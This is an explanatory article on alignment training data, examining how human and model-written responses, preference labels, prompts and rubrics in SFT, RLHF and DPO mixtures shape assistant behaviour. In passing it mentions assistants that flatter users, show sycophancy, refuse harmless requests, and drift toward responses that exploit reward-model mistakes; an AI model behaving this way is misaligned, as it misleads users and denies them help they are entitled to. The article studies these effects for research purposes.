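# Human-written and model-labeled data in alignment mixtures: what comes from the annotator and what from the prompts

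## What "human" and "model" sources mean in alignment data

Alignment data are the examples and judgments that developers use to turn a pretrained language model, which only continues text, into an assistant that answers questions and declines some requests. At first, people supplied nearly all of this data. Language models now supply much of it by writing example answers and judging which answer is better, and many assistants are trained on a mixture of human and model data.

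Mixing human and model sources makes it hard to say where an assistant's habits come from. If it invents facts, hedges too much, flatters its user or refuses harmless requests, the cause may be whoever wrote or judged the data. It may also be the prompts, meaning the topics, formats and kinds of user in the data. Comparing "human" with "model" data doesn't easily separate these causes, because a single training record usually has both human and model authors.

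### Training stages

Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which they train the model to reproduce given responses to given prompts. A prompt is whatever a user sends, such as a question, a request, or a document with an instruction. The best-known early example is OpenAI's InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how about 40 contractors wrote answers to roughly 13,000 prompts, and how OpenAI then fine-tuned GPT-3 on these prompts and answers.

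Good answers are slow to write, and for qualities such as tone or safety there is often no single right answer to copy. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give this as the reason for the next stage: people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. A comparison yields a preference pair, meaning two responses to one prompt with a label that marks the better one. From many such pairs developers train a reward model, which scores responses. It is often a language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number, and training fits the scores to the formula

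$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred response, $y_l$ the other response, $r$ the score, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. If one response scores 2 points higher than the other, the formula gives it an 88% chance of being preferred; if the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. The predictions depend only on the difference between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change them. A reward model therefore ranks responses without measuring their quality on an absolute scale.

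In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the assistant writes responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, typically proximal policy optimization (PPO), shifts the assistant towards high-scoring responses. A penalty keeps the assistant close to the SFT model, since it may otherwise drift towards responses that exploit the reward model's mistakes. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) works the same way, except that the reward is based on a model's judgments rather than people's.

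Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. For each preference pair, training increases

$$\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model in training gives to a response, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that the starting model gave to it, and $\beta$ is a scaling constant. In words, training widens the gap between the two responses' probabilities, measured from where the model started.

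DPO uses only responses that are already in the dataset. RLHF also needs unlabelled prompts for the model to respond to during training. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 of them, all from OpenAI's customers, so the prompt mix could shape InstructGPT even at a stage that involved no annotators. Some recent open models add reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a program, rather than a person or a model, checks a maths answer or a formatting rule.

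### Four parts of a training record

*AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides preference data into annotations (the preference labels), response pairs and prompts, which it calls "instructions". The paper criticizes earlier work for not separating them, since a gain credited to better annotation might have come from more varied prompts. It helps to add a fourth part, the annotation instructions, which are the guidelines or rubric the annotator was told to apply. Each of the four can come from a person or a model.

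The first example is an SFT record whose parts all come from people. Ouyang and colleagues illustrate what customers asked with the prompt "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career". In a record like this, the customer wrote the prompt, a contractor wrote the response, and OpenAI's researchers wrote the guidelines that the contractor followed. There is no preference label, though the decision to keep the record in the training set works a little like one.

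By contrast, GPT-4o wrote both the problem and the solution in a maths record from *Tülu 3*, an open recipe for turning Meta's Llama 3.1 base models into assistants (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave GPT-4o a short persona, such as a machine learning researcher, and asked it to invent a problem to suit. Their request is the only human contribution to the record. WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, falls between these extremes. The same recipe takes 100,000 prompts from it along with GPT-4's replies, and those records could equally be called human or synthetic.

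Liu and colleagues illustrate a preference record with an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the responses of many models. A person asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL, a small older model, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and advised checking a recent source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer. So people wrote the prompt and gave the label, under instructions from the researchers who designed the study, but models wrote both responses.

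The record also doesn't show whether the annotator cared that GPT-4's answer is more up to date, longer or more cautious than the other. A reward model might learn to favor any of these qualities. The annotator could reward the caveat only because GPT-4 had included one, since a label source can choose only among the responses it is given.

Most of what is called human preference data consists of human labels on model-written responses. In InstructGPT, the standard example of learning from human feedback, contractors ranked four to nine outputs from OpenAI's own models for each of 33,000 prompts. This required at least 132,000 model-written responses, about ten times the number of answers the contractors wrote themselves. Each ranking gives between 6 pairwise comparisons (for four outputs) and 36 (for nine).

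Annotation instructions need a separate place in the scheme because they can change while the annotator stays the same. Ouyang and colleagues prioritised helpfulness to the user when they collected training data, but asked labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The same person could give the same pair opposite labels under the two sets of instructions.

When the annotator is a model, one can measure the effect of its instructions. He et al. had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct score responses under six different scoring prompts, then ran DPO on the resulting pairs, keeping the set of prompts and the number of pairs fixed. The starting model averaged 34.0 over five benchmarks. Training on pairs scored with the plainest scoring prompt, which presents one response at a time, raised the average to 43.5, while the most elaborate one raised it to 40.3. The elaborate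 prompt included detailed guidelines for each task, which were themselves written by a language model. Adding those guidelines to an otherwise similar scoring prompt lowered the average by 0.9 points. These benchmarks measure general ability and might not show a change in hedging or flattery.

### Where authorship gets murky

A contractor may paste the prompt into a chatbot and submit the reply, so that the dataset records a model's response as human. This is unlikely in the data of Ouyang and colleagues, who published before ChatGPT was released, but later sets of "human-written" answers lack that protection. Undisclosed chatbot use pushes experimental results towards "no difference". If 30% of the responses in the human arm came from a chatbot much like the one used in the model arm, and behaviour shifted in proportion to the mix, a true difference of 10 points between human and model data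 would be measured as 7. A null result from a dataset with no check on authorship is therefore weak evidence. Chatbot use is even harder to detect in preference labels, because a click lacks the recognisable style that a pasted paragraph may have.

Editing also blurs authorship. A person who corrects a model's draft will fix the mistakes they notice and probably leave most of the rest, including the order of the points, the caveats and any false statement that looked plausible. Whether to call the result human depends on the behaviour under study, because the editor's knowledge may matter most for factual errors, while the draft probably matters most for refusal style or hedging. A useful record would name both the drafter and the editor.

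People can also shape model-written data without editing it, by setting the criteria for which responses to keep. OLMo 3 is a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, which also led Tülu 3. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that, for part of the programming data, the team had the reasoning model QwQ-32B write up to 16 answers per prompt and kept those that passed test cases from GPT-4.1. The team also dropped responses that mentioned other developers, repeated themselves too much or, in their reasoning, reflected Chinese political values.

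Some model judges apply criteria set by people. For most of the Tülu 3 preference data, GPT-4o rated each response from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. Lambert and colleagues took the response with the highest average rating as the preferred one and drew the other at random from those with lower averages. GPT-4o is the label source, but people chose the four criteria. This resembles human annotation, because InstructGPT's contractors also applied someone else's guidelines. Those contractors agreed on 72.6% of comparisons, so the written instructions left plenty of room for individual judgment or noise.

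An experiment by Lambert and colleagues partly shows how much of such a label comes from the rubric and how much from the judge. Varying only the judge, they had five models label the same responses to 10,000 prompts, then trained a model on each set of labels. The resulting models averaged between 56.6 (Llama 3.1 70B as judge) and 57.3 (GPT-4o as judge) on the team's benchmarks. This very small spread could mean that the labels depend mostly on the rubric and the responses, or only that these judges had learned similar preferences in their own training. Because every judge was a model, the experiment doesn't show how a human judge would have compared.

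### Human preferences inherited through a teacher

The hardest case arises when developers fine-tune a student model on a teacher model's answers, because the teacher has usually been through preference training itself. Suppose contractors tend to favour warm, confident replies. A reward model fitted to their labels scores such replies higher, and reinforcement learning moves the teacher towards them. If developers then fine-tune the student on 100,000 of the teacher's answers, the student can also become warm and confident, even though no person wrote or judged any of those answers.

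Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) concede in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that a sizable portion of the SFT data for SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 comes from frontier models that had already undergone preference alignment. These three model families have public training recipes, but the frontier models' recipes are closed, so the influence of that earlier alignment cannot be traced. This limits the paper's main result, that the three families are already about as sycophantic after SFT as at the end of training, because human preferences may still have contributed through the frontier models.

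A base model may inherit habits from earlier assistants even before SFT. The last stage of OLMo 3's base-model training includes long scientific documents, some with added exercises written by OLMo 2 Instruct 32B, an assistant that had already been post-trained. Documents with these exercises make up about 16% of that stage's tokens for the 7B model, according to *Olmo 3*.

Experiments that use "model data" therefore need to name the model. Comparing human answers with GPT-4o's answers means comparing people who wrote answers directly with other people whose preferences influenced GPT-4o through OpenAI's training. GPT-4o's answers also reflect everything else that went into the model, so a result found with one teacher model may well not hold for another.

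### What the open mixtures contain

Tülu 3, the best documented of the three families, has an SFT mixture of 939,344 records. Lambert and colleagues generally kept existing responses written by people or frontier models, and used GPT-4o to write new ones where the original was missing or came from a weaker model. They do not give an overall human share, but their counts by source allow an estimate.

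| Who wrote the response | Sources | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | OpenAssistant (volunteers), No Robots (expert workers), a few hand-written answers | 16,872 | 1.8% |
| Models | WildChat, five persona-based sets, WildGuardMix | 434,919 | 46.3% |
| Not attributed source by source | FLAN v2, Aya, SciRIFF, TableGPT, and several maths, code and safety sets | 487,553 | 51.9% |

The last row leaves wide bounds on the human share. FLAN v2, for instance, compiles older language-processing tasks whose answers weren't written as chatbot replies. If every response in FLAN v2, Aya, SciRIFF and TableGPT counts as human-written, and the maths, code and safety sets count as model-written, the human share reaches about 24%. Models also wrote many of the prompts. GPT-4o invented the tasks in the five persona-based sets, which alone make up 30% of the mixture. Comparing the table's human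 rows with its model rows would mean comparing general chat with mostly maths and programming exercises.

The preference mixtures for Tülu 3 hold 271,409 pairs for the 8B model and 334,302 for the 70B model. Lambert and colleagues report that models wrote the responses and GPT-4o judged them, with one exception. For 19,890 pairs in the 8B mixture, GPT-4o rewrote a prompt to relax one of its constraints, and the answer to the altered prompt became the rejected response to the original. The way the team built these pairs determined their labels, and no judge reviewed them.

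The same team also kept the prompts of three existing preference datasets but regenerated both the responses and the labels. Models trained on the new versions did better than models trained on the originals. Because the responses and labels changed together, the gain cannot be credited to the judge alone.

OLMo 3 replaces more human text than Tülu 3. The SFT mixture for its 7B reasoning model has 2,268,468 records. It reuses prompts from OpenAssistant, but where Tülu 3 generally kept the volunteers' answers, the OLMo 3 team replaced them with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Together, OpenAssistant and WildChat supply 4% of the records. A single maths source supplies 33%, but each of its problems appears about 16 times with different solutions, so its 752,997 records contain roughly 47,000 distinct problems. For the non-reasoning version of OLMo 3, the team kept the prompts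 but replaced older completions from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1.

OLMo 3's preference data contains 125,000 response pairs labelled by a GPT judge and 125,000 "delta learning" pairs, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). In a delta learning pair, the preferred response always comes from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. No person or model compares the two responses. The researchers label every pair by assuming that the larger model's answer is better, which is hard to call either a human or a model judgment. Training on these pairs rewards any stylistic habit that distinguishes the larger model from the smaller one, along with the larger model's competence.

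SmolLM3, a 3B model, follows the same broad sequence, with a variant of DPO as its preference stage. Yang and colleagues estimate that it processes about 43 times as many examples in SFT as in preference training, compared with 17 times for OLMo 3 and 7 times for Tülu 3. The writers of SFT responses therefore account for far more examples than the judges of preference pairs do. But the number of examples is a poor guide to influence. The OLMo 3 team found that further SFT on Qwen3-32B's answers made its reasoning model worse, while preference training on the same kind of answers, each paired with a weaker one, made it better.

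## How to separate the annotator's effect from the prompts' effect

Separating the effect of the response source from that of the prompts requires training models on different versions of the data and comparing how they behave, because record counts show only who supplied the data. Let $Y(p, s)$ be the rate of some behaviour, such as hedging, in a model trained on prompt set $p$ with responses from source $s$. The source effect is the change in $Y$ when only the source changes, and the prompt effect is the change when only the prompts change. The two interact if the size of the source effect depends on the prompts.

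### The crossed design

A crossed design trains one model on each combination of source and prompt set, so two sources and two prompt sets require four models. The hedging rates below are invented.

| | Human responses | Model responses |
|---|---|---|
| Human prompts | 10% | 25% |
| Model prompts | 15% | 40% |

Someone who trained only the all-human and all-model versions would find a gap of 30 points, and might credit all of it to the responses. The other two models make it possible to split the gap. Model responses raise hedging by 15 points on human prompts and by 25 on model prompts, so the average source effect is 20 points. Model prompts raise hedging by 5 points with human responses and by 15 with model responses, so the average prompt effect is 10. The interaction is the difference between the two source effects:

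$$[Y(\text{model},\text{model}) - Y(\text{model},\text{human})] - [Y(\text{human},\text{model}) - Y(\text{human},\text{human})] = 25 - 15 = 10$$

The two averages always add up to the full gap, because they average over the two routes from the all-human dataset to the all-model one. Changing the responses first gives 15 points for the source and then 15 for the prompts. Changing the prompts first gives 5 for the prompts and then 25 for the source. For a developer who already has human prompts and only needs to decide who should answer them, the relevant source effect is 15 points rather than the average of 20.

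The interaction also depends on whether the rates are compared as differences or as ratios. Model responses multiply the hedging rate by 2.5 on human prompts and by 2.7 on model prompts, so as a ratio, the source effect hardly depends on the prompts. It's therefore best to report all four rates. All four models also need to answer the same test questions, or differences between the questions will affect the comparison.

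Human responses to model prompts are probably the hardest combination to find, since developers usually generate prompts to save human work. Human prompts with model responses are easier to find. *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2025) takes 453,889 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and discards the original replies, which came from many models. It replaces them with replies from a single teacher model, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct in one version of the dataset and Gemma-2-27B-IT in another. Comparing students trained on the two versions would show the effect of changing the teacher. Comparing either teacher with people would require human answers to the same prompts, or at least to a random sample of them.

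Filtering can undo this kind of match. The team dropped responses of more than 2,000 tokens, assuming they were repetitive. If one teacher exceeded that limit on coding prompts more often than the others did, its version would lose more of those prompts. A fair comparison keeps only the prompts for which every source has a surviving response.

Preference data need a bigger design because each of the four parts of a record can come from a person or a model, which gives 16 combinations. Most experiments vary one part and hold the others fixed, so they measure its effect under one set of conditions and can't detect interactions between parts.

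### Why one training run is not enough

Two models trained on identical data still differ, because the order of the examples and the starting values of any new parameters are random. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) writes the result of a run as

$$f_q(S,\xi) = F_q(S) + \varepsilon_q(S,\xi)$$

Here $f_q(S,\xi)$ is the model's output on test question $q$ after training on dataset $S$ with random seed $\xi$, $F_q(S)$ is the average over all seeds, and $\varepsilon_q$ is the noise. A source effect is a difference between two values of $F$, but a single run gives only $f$. Averaging over $n$ seeds divides the typical size of the noise by $\sqrt{n}$. Adding test questions can't replace averaging over seeds, because all the questions share the same training run, so their noise is correlated.

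The noise between seeds can be large. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports three fine-tuning runs of a 35-billion-parameter model that differed only in their seed. Accuracy varied by 7.7 points, and this variation exceeded the effect of every change to the data or recipe that the researchers tried. They estimated a standard deviation of 4.4 points, but with only three runs the 95% interval is wide, from 2.3 to 27.7. The noise also depends on the measure. The language of the reasoning did not vary between seeds, as all three models reasoned entirely in Greek, which the researchers were training for.

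If hedging had the same standard deviation of 4.4 points, the invented 20-point source effect would have a standard error of 4.4 points with one run per combination. The 10-point interaction would have a standard error of 8.8 points, because it combines four noisy rates without averaging them. With four seeds per combination, or 16 runs, the standard errors would fall to 2.2 and 4.4 points. An experiment that can detect a source effect may therefore be too small to show whether that effect depends on the prompts.

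Few experiments repeat training this way. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) attributes this to the cost of fine-tuning large models, and notes that there is little research on how seeds affect behavioural measures such as bias. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) is an exception, with three seeds for each of eleven data mixtures, five training methods and three base models. The typical standard deviation of its score for political agreement ranged from 0.012 to 0.076 across models and methods, and was lowest for DPO on all three base models. This suggests that preference experiments with DPO may need fewer seeds than SFT experiments, at least for this kind of behaviour.

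### What else changes with the source

Even on the same prompts, human and model responses differ in ways besides authorship, such as length. Whether to control for a difference depends on the question. A developer who wants to know what will happen if GPT-4.1 replaces the contractors should not control for length, since any extra length comes with the replacement. A researcher who wants to know whether people and models differ in when they choose to hedge should control for it, because a longer response has more room for caveats. The researcher can do this by comparing only human and model responses of similar length, but should match them within each prompt, because keeping all the long human responses would mostly keep the prompts that call for long answers.

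The number of examples is easier to equalize than their quality, though people often leave it uneven because model responses are cheap. A model's answers may contain fewer errors than those of a contractor paid by the task, but more than those of a specialist with an hour to spend. With only one group of human writers, researchers can't tell whether a result comes from the writers being human or from their skill and working conditions. Adding a second group that differs in skill or working conditions would help.

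The least obvious confound is how close the responses are to what the trained model would have written anyway. Researchers usually measure this with perplexity:

$$\text{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big)$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens in response $y$, and $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives to each token after the prompt $x$ and the tokens before it. A perplexity of 5 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as if it had to choose between five equally likely tokens.

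Low perplexity seems to make data easier to learn from. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape* (2025), a dataset's perplexity under the base model predicted the gains from fine-tuning better than text length or topic similarity to the test did. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (2025) reports that a model's own responses have lower perplexity than reference answers, and that training on higher-perplexity data could hurt the model's performance on other tasks more. Both results are correlations, but they suggest that model-written data may have an advantage unrelated to better judgment.

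Human responses also seem to move a model further from where it started. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) compares Llama models fine-tuned on human data, on one model's data and on several models' data. It measures the perplexity of each model's output under the original Llama, or how improbable the original model rates that text. Perplexity rose most after training on human data. So if human data led to more factual errors than model data, the cause could be the unfamiliar wording. To check, one could have the student model rephrase the human answers without changing their content, and train on the rephrased answers as well. If the errors persisted, wording would be an unlikely explanation.

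### Comparing whole datasets

Most public preference datasets differ in many ways at once. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained the same 13B model, Tülu 2, with DPO on 14 of these datasets separately and averaged the scores of each resulting model over categories such as reasoning, truthfulness and safety. The starting model scored 56.8. The best result, 61.0, came from UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 judged responses from a range of models. The best result from a dataset with human labels was 58.1, from Anthropic's HH-RLHF. They conclude that synthetic data generally works better than human-annotated data.

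This is reasonable advice on which existing dataset to download, but it is much weaker evidence about human and model judges, because the 14 datasets also differ in their prompts and responses and range from 6,949 to 500,000 pairs. Some narrower comparisons from the same experiments are more informative.

| Datasets compared | What differs | Average scores |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF | Prompts, responses, label source, instructions, number of pairs | 61.0 and 58.1 |
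| AlpacaFarm with GPT-4 labels and with human labels | Label source, number of pairs (19,465 and 9,686) and possibly the pairs themselves | 56.9 and 56.2 |
| UltraFeedback with scores per aspect and with one overall score | Kind of score behind the label | 61.0 and 60.3 |
| UltraFeedback's FLAN v2 prompts and its ShareGPT prompts | Prompts, number of pairs (20,939 and 19,948) | 58.9 and 57.9 |

The AlpacaFarm datasets come closest to a test of the label source. Training on GPT-4's labels scores 0.7 points higher than training on human labels, but there are twice as many GPT-4 labels. The gap is no larger than the difference between two ways of scoring UltraFeedback, and smaller than the one-point difference between two of UltraFeedback's prompt sources, both labeled by GPT-4. Gaps this small may also be partly training noise.

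Prompts can affect individual scores more than the average shows. The model trained on ShareGPT prompts, which come from users' conversations with chatbots, scored 87.5 on safety, while the one trained on FLAN v2 prompts scored 91.3. The strength of the models that wrote the responses made little difference by comparison. Ivison and colleagues trained on three subsets of 10,000 pairs, with responses from UltraFeedback's strongest, middling and weakest models, and got averages of 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5.

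Datasets with human labels also differ widely in how they affect safety. Training on the 2024 release of Chatbot Arena, where volunteers write prompts and vote between two anonymous models, cut the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1. Training on HH-RLHF instead raised it to 93.1. Ivison and colleagues suggest that Chatbot Arena's volunteers tend to prefer more toxic responses, but the volunteers also wrote the prompts, which may also have contributed.

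In a cleaner test of prompts from the same paper, Ivison and colleagues kept each reward model fixed during reinforcement learning and changed only the unlabelled prompts that the assistant answered. Mixing maths and coding prompts into UltraFeedback's lowered the overall average by 0.3 to 0.7 points with each of four reward models. Prompts from the training set of GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems, raised the best model's score on that benchmark from 46% to 62%, but only with a 70B reward model. With a 13B reward model trained on UltraFeedback, results got worse on any prompts other than UltraFeedback's. The value of the prompts therefore depended on the reward model, so the two effects interact.

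### Varying one part at a time

He and colleagues designed their experiments to address this problem. Besides the six scoring prompts, they tested the other parts of a preference dataset one at a time, keeping the rest as constant as they could. The table shows the differences in average benchmark score after DPO.

| Part | Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Annotations | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as judge, against a specialized reward model | +1.4 |
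| Prompts | Those on which several models' responses got similar scores, against those two models had rated top quality | +2.2 |
| Response pairs | Moderate gap between the two scores, against a small gap | +1.29 |
| Response pairs | Moderate gap, against a large gap | +5.42 |
| Response pairs | Preferred response scores at least 8 out of 9, against at most 6 | +9.35 |
| Response pairs | One response from the trained model and one from another model, against both from other models | +1.38 |
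| Response pairs | The same mix, against both from the trained model | +2.56 |

The specialized reward model scored 94.3 on RewardBench, a benchmark that checks whether reward models pick the better of two responses, and Llama scored only 84.0. Llama's labels still produced the better assistant, so choosing the judge with the higher RewardBench score doesn't guarantee a better assistant.

A further test shows that a dataset's effect depends on more than the share of responses from each source. He and colleagues always took half the responses from the model being trained and half from other models, but varied which were preferred. The trained model averaged 29.4 over three benchmarks when the preferred and rejected responses each included both kinds, 23.4 when its own responses were always preferred, and 15.9 when they were always rejected. He and colleagues think the model learned a shortcut,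 telling preferred responses from rejected ones by their style. A dataset in which human answers were always preferred to model answers might lead to the same shortcut. It would also make the effect of the response source impossible to separate from the effect of the label.

He and colleagues then added their improvements one after another, with 14,000 pairs at each step. The simpler scoring prompt raised the average from 40.37 to 42.15, better response pairs raised it to 44.61, and better prompts raised it to 45.68. They interpret the gains of 1.78, 2.46 and 1.07 points as independent contributions. But they tested only one of the six possible orders, so the 1.07 points are the gain from better prompts when the labels and pairs have already been improved. As in the invented hedging example, the figure could be quite different if the prompts changed first.

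The prompts weren't fully independent of the annotator either, because He and colleagues selected them using the judge's scores. A different judge might have selected different prompts. The main findings still held when the team repeated key experiments with UltraFeedback's prompts and with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as judge. Every annotator was a model, so these experiments don't show what would change with human labels.

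Matching the data during collection avoids some of these difficulties. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models learn better from ratings of single responses or from choices between two. Earlier datasets had only one format or the other, so comparing the formats also meant comparing different prompts and responses. Wang and colleagues had the same annotators rate each response in a pair on a five-point scale, then say which was better and by how much. Converting the ratings into preferences would have saved work but lost information, because annotators still consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings.

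With the same prompts and responses, it mattered little whether reward models were trained on ratings or preferences. The best model trained on ratings scored 93.0 on RewardBench, and the best one trained from scratch on preferences scored 92.7. How the preferences were used mattered more, since a standard reward model that ignored preference strength scored 91.5.

The collection has limits even for the question it was designed to answer. Because annotators always gave ratings first, the ratings may have shaped their preferences. Annotators also favoured the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues can't say whether people prefer whichever response they read last or whether stronger models happened to supply more of the second responses. Showing each pair in both orders would have separated these two explanations.

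To compare human and model judges, one could give both the same pairs and guidelines. Both sets of labels would then need the same filtering. Wang and colleagues dropped outlying annotations, the 10% of tasks with the widest disagreement, and pairs with no clear winner. This raised agreement between annotators from 0.489 to 0.878 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. People and models may differ most on the contested pairs, so leaving them out could make the two kinds of judge look more alike than they are.

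### Swapping, removing and estimating influence

A crossed design swaps one source for another. Removing a source takes less work because nobody has to write new responses. One deletes the source's records, retrains the model and compares it with the original. But this also removes the prompts and shrinks the dataset. Deleting the OpenAssistant records from Tülu 3, for example, would remove the volunteers' questions as well as their answers. The comparison therefore shows the effect of the whole source, which is useful for deciding whether to keep it but much less useful for explaining why it matters.

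Training noise also makes it hard to measure the effect of removing a small amount of data. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) found that changing the order of just two images in a set of handwritten digits could make the estimated importance of one of them much higher or lower. They propose training many models with and without the data, then using a statistical test to see whether the results are distinguishable. *LoRIF* (2026) shows how much training such measurements can take. To measure the effect of removing each of 50 examples from a training set of 1,024, the researchers trained GPT-2 small, a very small model by current standards, 2,550 times. They used 50 seeds, and all runs with the same seed shared their starting parameters and data order so that some of the noise would cancel out. Sharing seeds would also help when comparing data sources.

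Influence functions estimate the effect of removal without retraining. For a group $S$ of training examples, the standard estimate is

$$\hat{I}(S) = \frac{1}{N}\,\nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1} \sum_{i \in S} \nabla \ell_i(\hat\theta)$$

Here $N$ is the number of training examples, $\hat\theta$ the trained parameters, $\ell_i$ the model's loss on example $i$, and $f$ the quantity of interest, such as the loss on some test answers. The gradient $\nabla \ell_i$ describes how the loss on example $i$ changes with the parameters. The matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the training loss, and its inverse converts the gradient into an estimated shift in the parameters due to example $i$. Multiplying that shift by $\nabla f$ gives the estimated change in $f$.

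This estimate for a group is the sum of the estimates for its members. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) points out that this follows from the approximation and isn't true of actual retraining. Suppose two datasets both teach an assistant to be blunt. Removing either one may change little, because the other still teaches the habit, while removing both may change a lot. The separate effects would then add up to less than the joint effect. When adding the datasets, the separate effects would add up to more than the joint effect, because the second teaches little that the first hasn't already taught.

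Examples can also be worth more together than separately. Heo and colleagues prove that, for a simple classifier, similar examples with different labels complement each other because together they show where the boundary lies. By analogy, a refusal of a dangerous request and a helpful answer to a similar but harmless one may teach more as a pair. Heo and colleagues propose adding a term for interactions between examples. This matched the results of actual retraining better than the plain sum did, but they tested it only on small models, the largest of which was an image classifier.

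Influence functions assume a small change to the data, so they are hard to apply to all the human-written records in a mixture, which form a large and fairly uniform group. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) reports that estimates for such groups can be useful even when they are far from the true effect size. Influence functions may therefore help to find the sources that matter most, but they are a poor way to decide whether a source adds 5 points of hedging or 15. Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty, which *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) examines in general terms. When a learner's behaviour affects its future training data, removing one example also changes the later data. In RLHF, a different preference label could change the reward model, and therefore the responses that the assistant writes and learns from next.

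### Finding biased labels

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, tested whether they could use influence functions to find biased labels in HH-RLHF. They took 15,000 pairs and flipped some labels to imitate a biased annotator. In one version, they flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour the longer response. In another, they flipped 4.17% to favour the response that language models had rated as more sycophantic. The prompts and responses stayed the same, so only the labels could account for any difference.

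Min and colleagues then trained a Llama-3-8B reward model on each version. They estimated how much each pair hurt the reward model's performance on a small validation set without the bias. For length, this set had 2,629 pairs in which the preferred response was helpful and short. For sycophancy, it had 171 pairs in which the preferred response was helpful and objective. They treated the pairs with the most harmful estimated influence as suspect.

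The usual measure of such a detector is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen flipped pair scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen unflipped one. Guessing gives 0.5. The influence method reached 0.80 for length and 0.711 for sycophancy, while other scoring methods reached about 0.6. It also caught more flipped pairs than GPT-4o at the same false-alarm rate, by 5.3% for length and 14.8% for sycophancy.

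An AUC of 0.711 is still too low for judging individual labels. A detector at about this level might catch half of the roughly 626 pairs flipped towards sycophancy while also flagging a fifth of the other 14,374. Only about one in ten flagged pairs would have been flipped. The method is more useful for deciding which labels people should check first. Min and colleagues tried this on the original data, without any flipped labels, using the validation set for length. Human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 most suspicious pairs to be mislabelled, compared with 13 of 100 random ones.

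In another experiment, Min and colleagues simulated an expert and a non-expert annotator who agreed on the correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity of every response but weighted these qualities differently. Using influence estimates to adjust the non-expert's weights raised agreement between their labels by 15.8%. Real annotators may also disagree about whether an answer is correct, which this simulation rules out.

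Min and colleagues compared biased with less biased labels, not human with model labels, but the same method could rank the labels in a mixed dataset. The ranking would depend heavily on the validation set, which defines what counts as bias. When they took validation pairs from HelpSteer2 instead of HH-RLHF, the AUC fell to 0.620. The two datasets differ in their prompts, responses and annotators, so the drop can't be attributed to the prompts alone. But it shows that a method for finding an annotator's bias can fail when the validation data come from a different dataset.

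## Human-written and model-written responses in fine-tuning

### What a model copies from the response writer

SFT adjusts a model's parameters $\theta$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t}\log p_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x_i, y_{i,<t})$$

where $x_i$ is the prompt of record $i$, $y_{i,t}$ is token $t$ of its response, and $N$ is the number of records. The formula makes no distinction between a token that states a fact and one that opens a bullet point, thanks the user or adds a caveat. The model therefore learns the writer's wording, format and level of detail along with the content. It also learns when the writer tended to agree with the user and when the writer declined.

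The evidence suggests that models learn style from fine-tuning responses more easily than knowledge. *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025) reports that Lin and colleagues compared token probabilities before and after fine-tuning and found that most of the changes fell on stylistic tokens, such as transitional words, while the knowledge came from the base model. The change in style may depend on what the prompts ask for. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) compares a base model with its instruction-tuned version and finds that style changed little in informational genres, while fiction moved further from human writing. That comparison covers all training after pretraining, so it can't show what SFT or the people who wrote its responses contributed.

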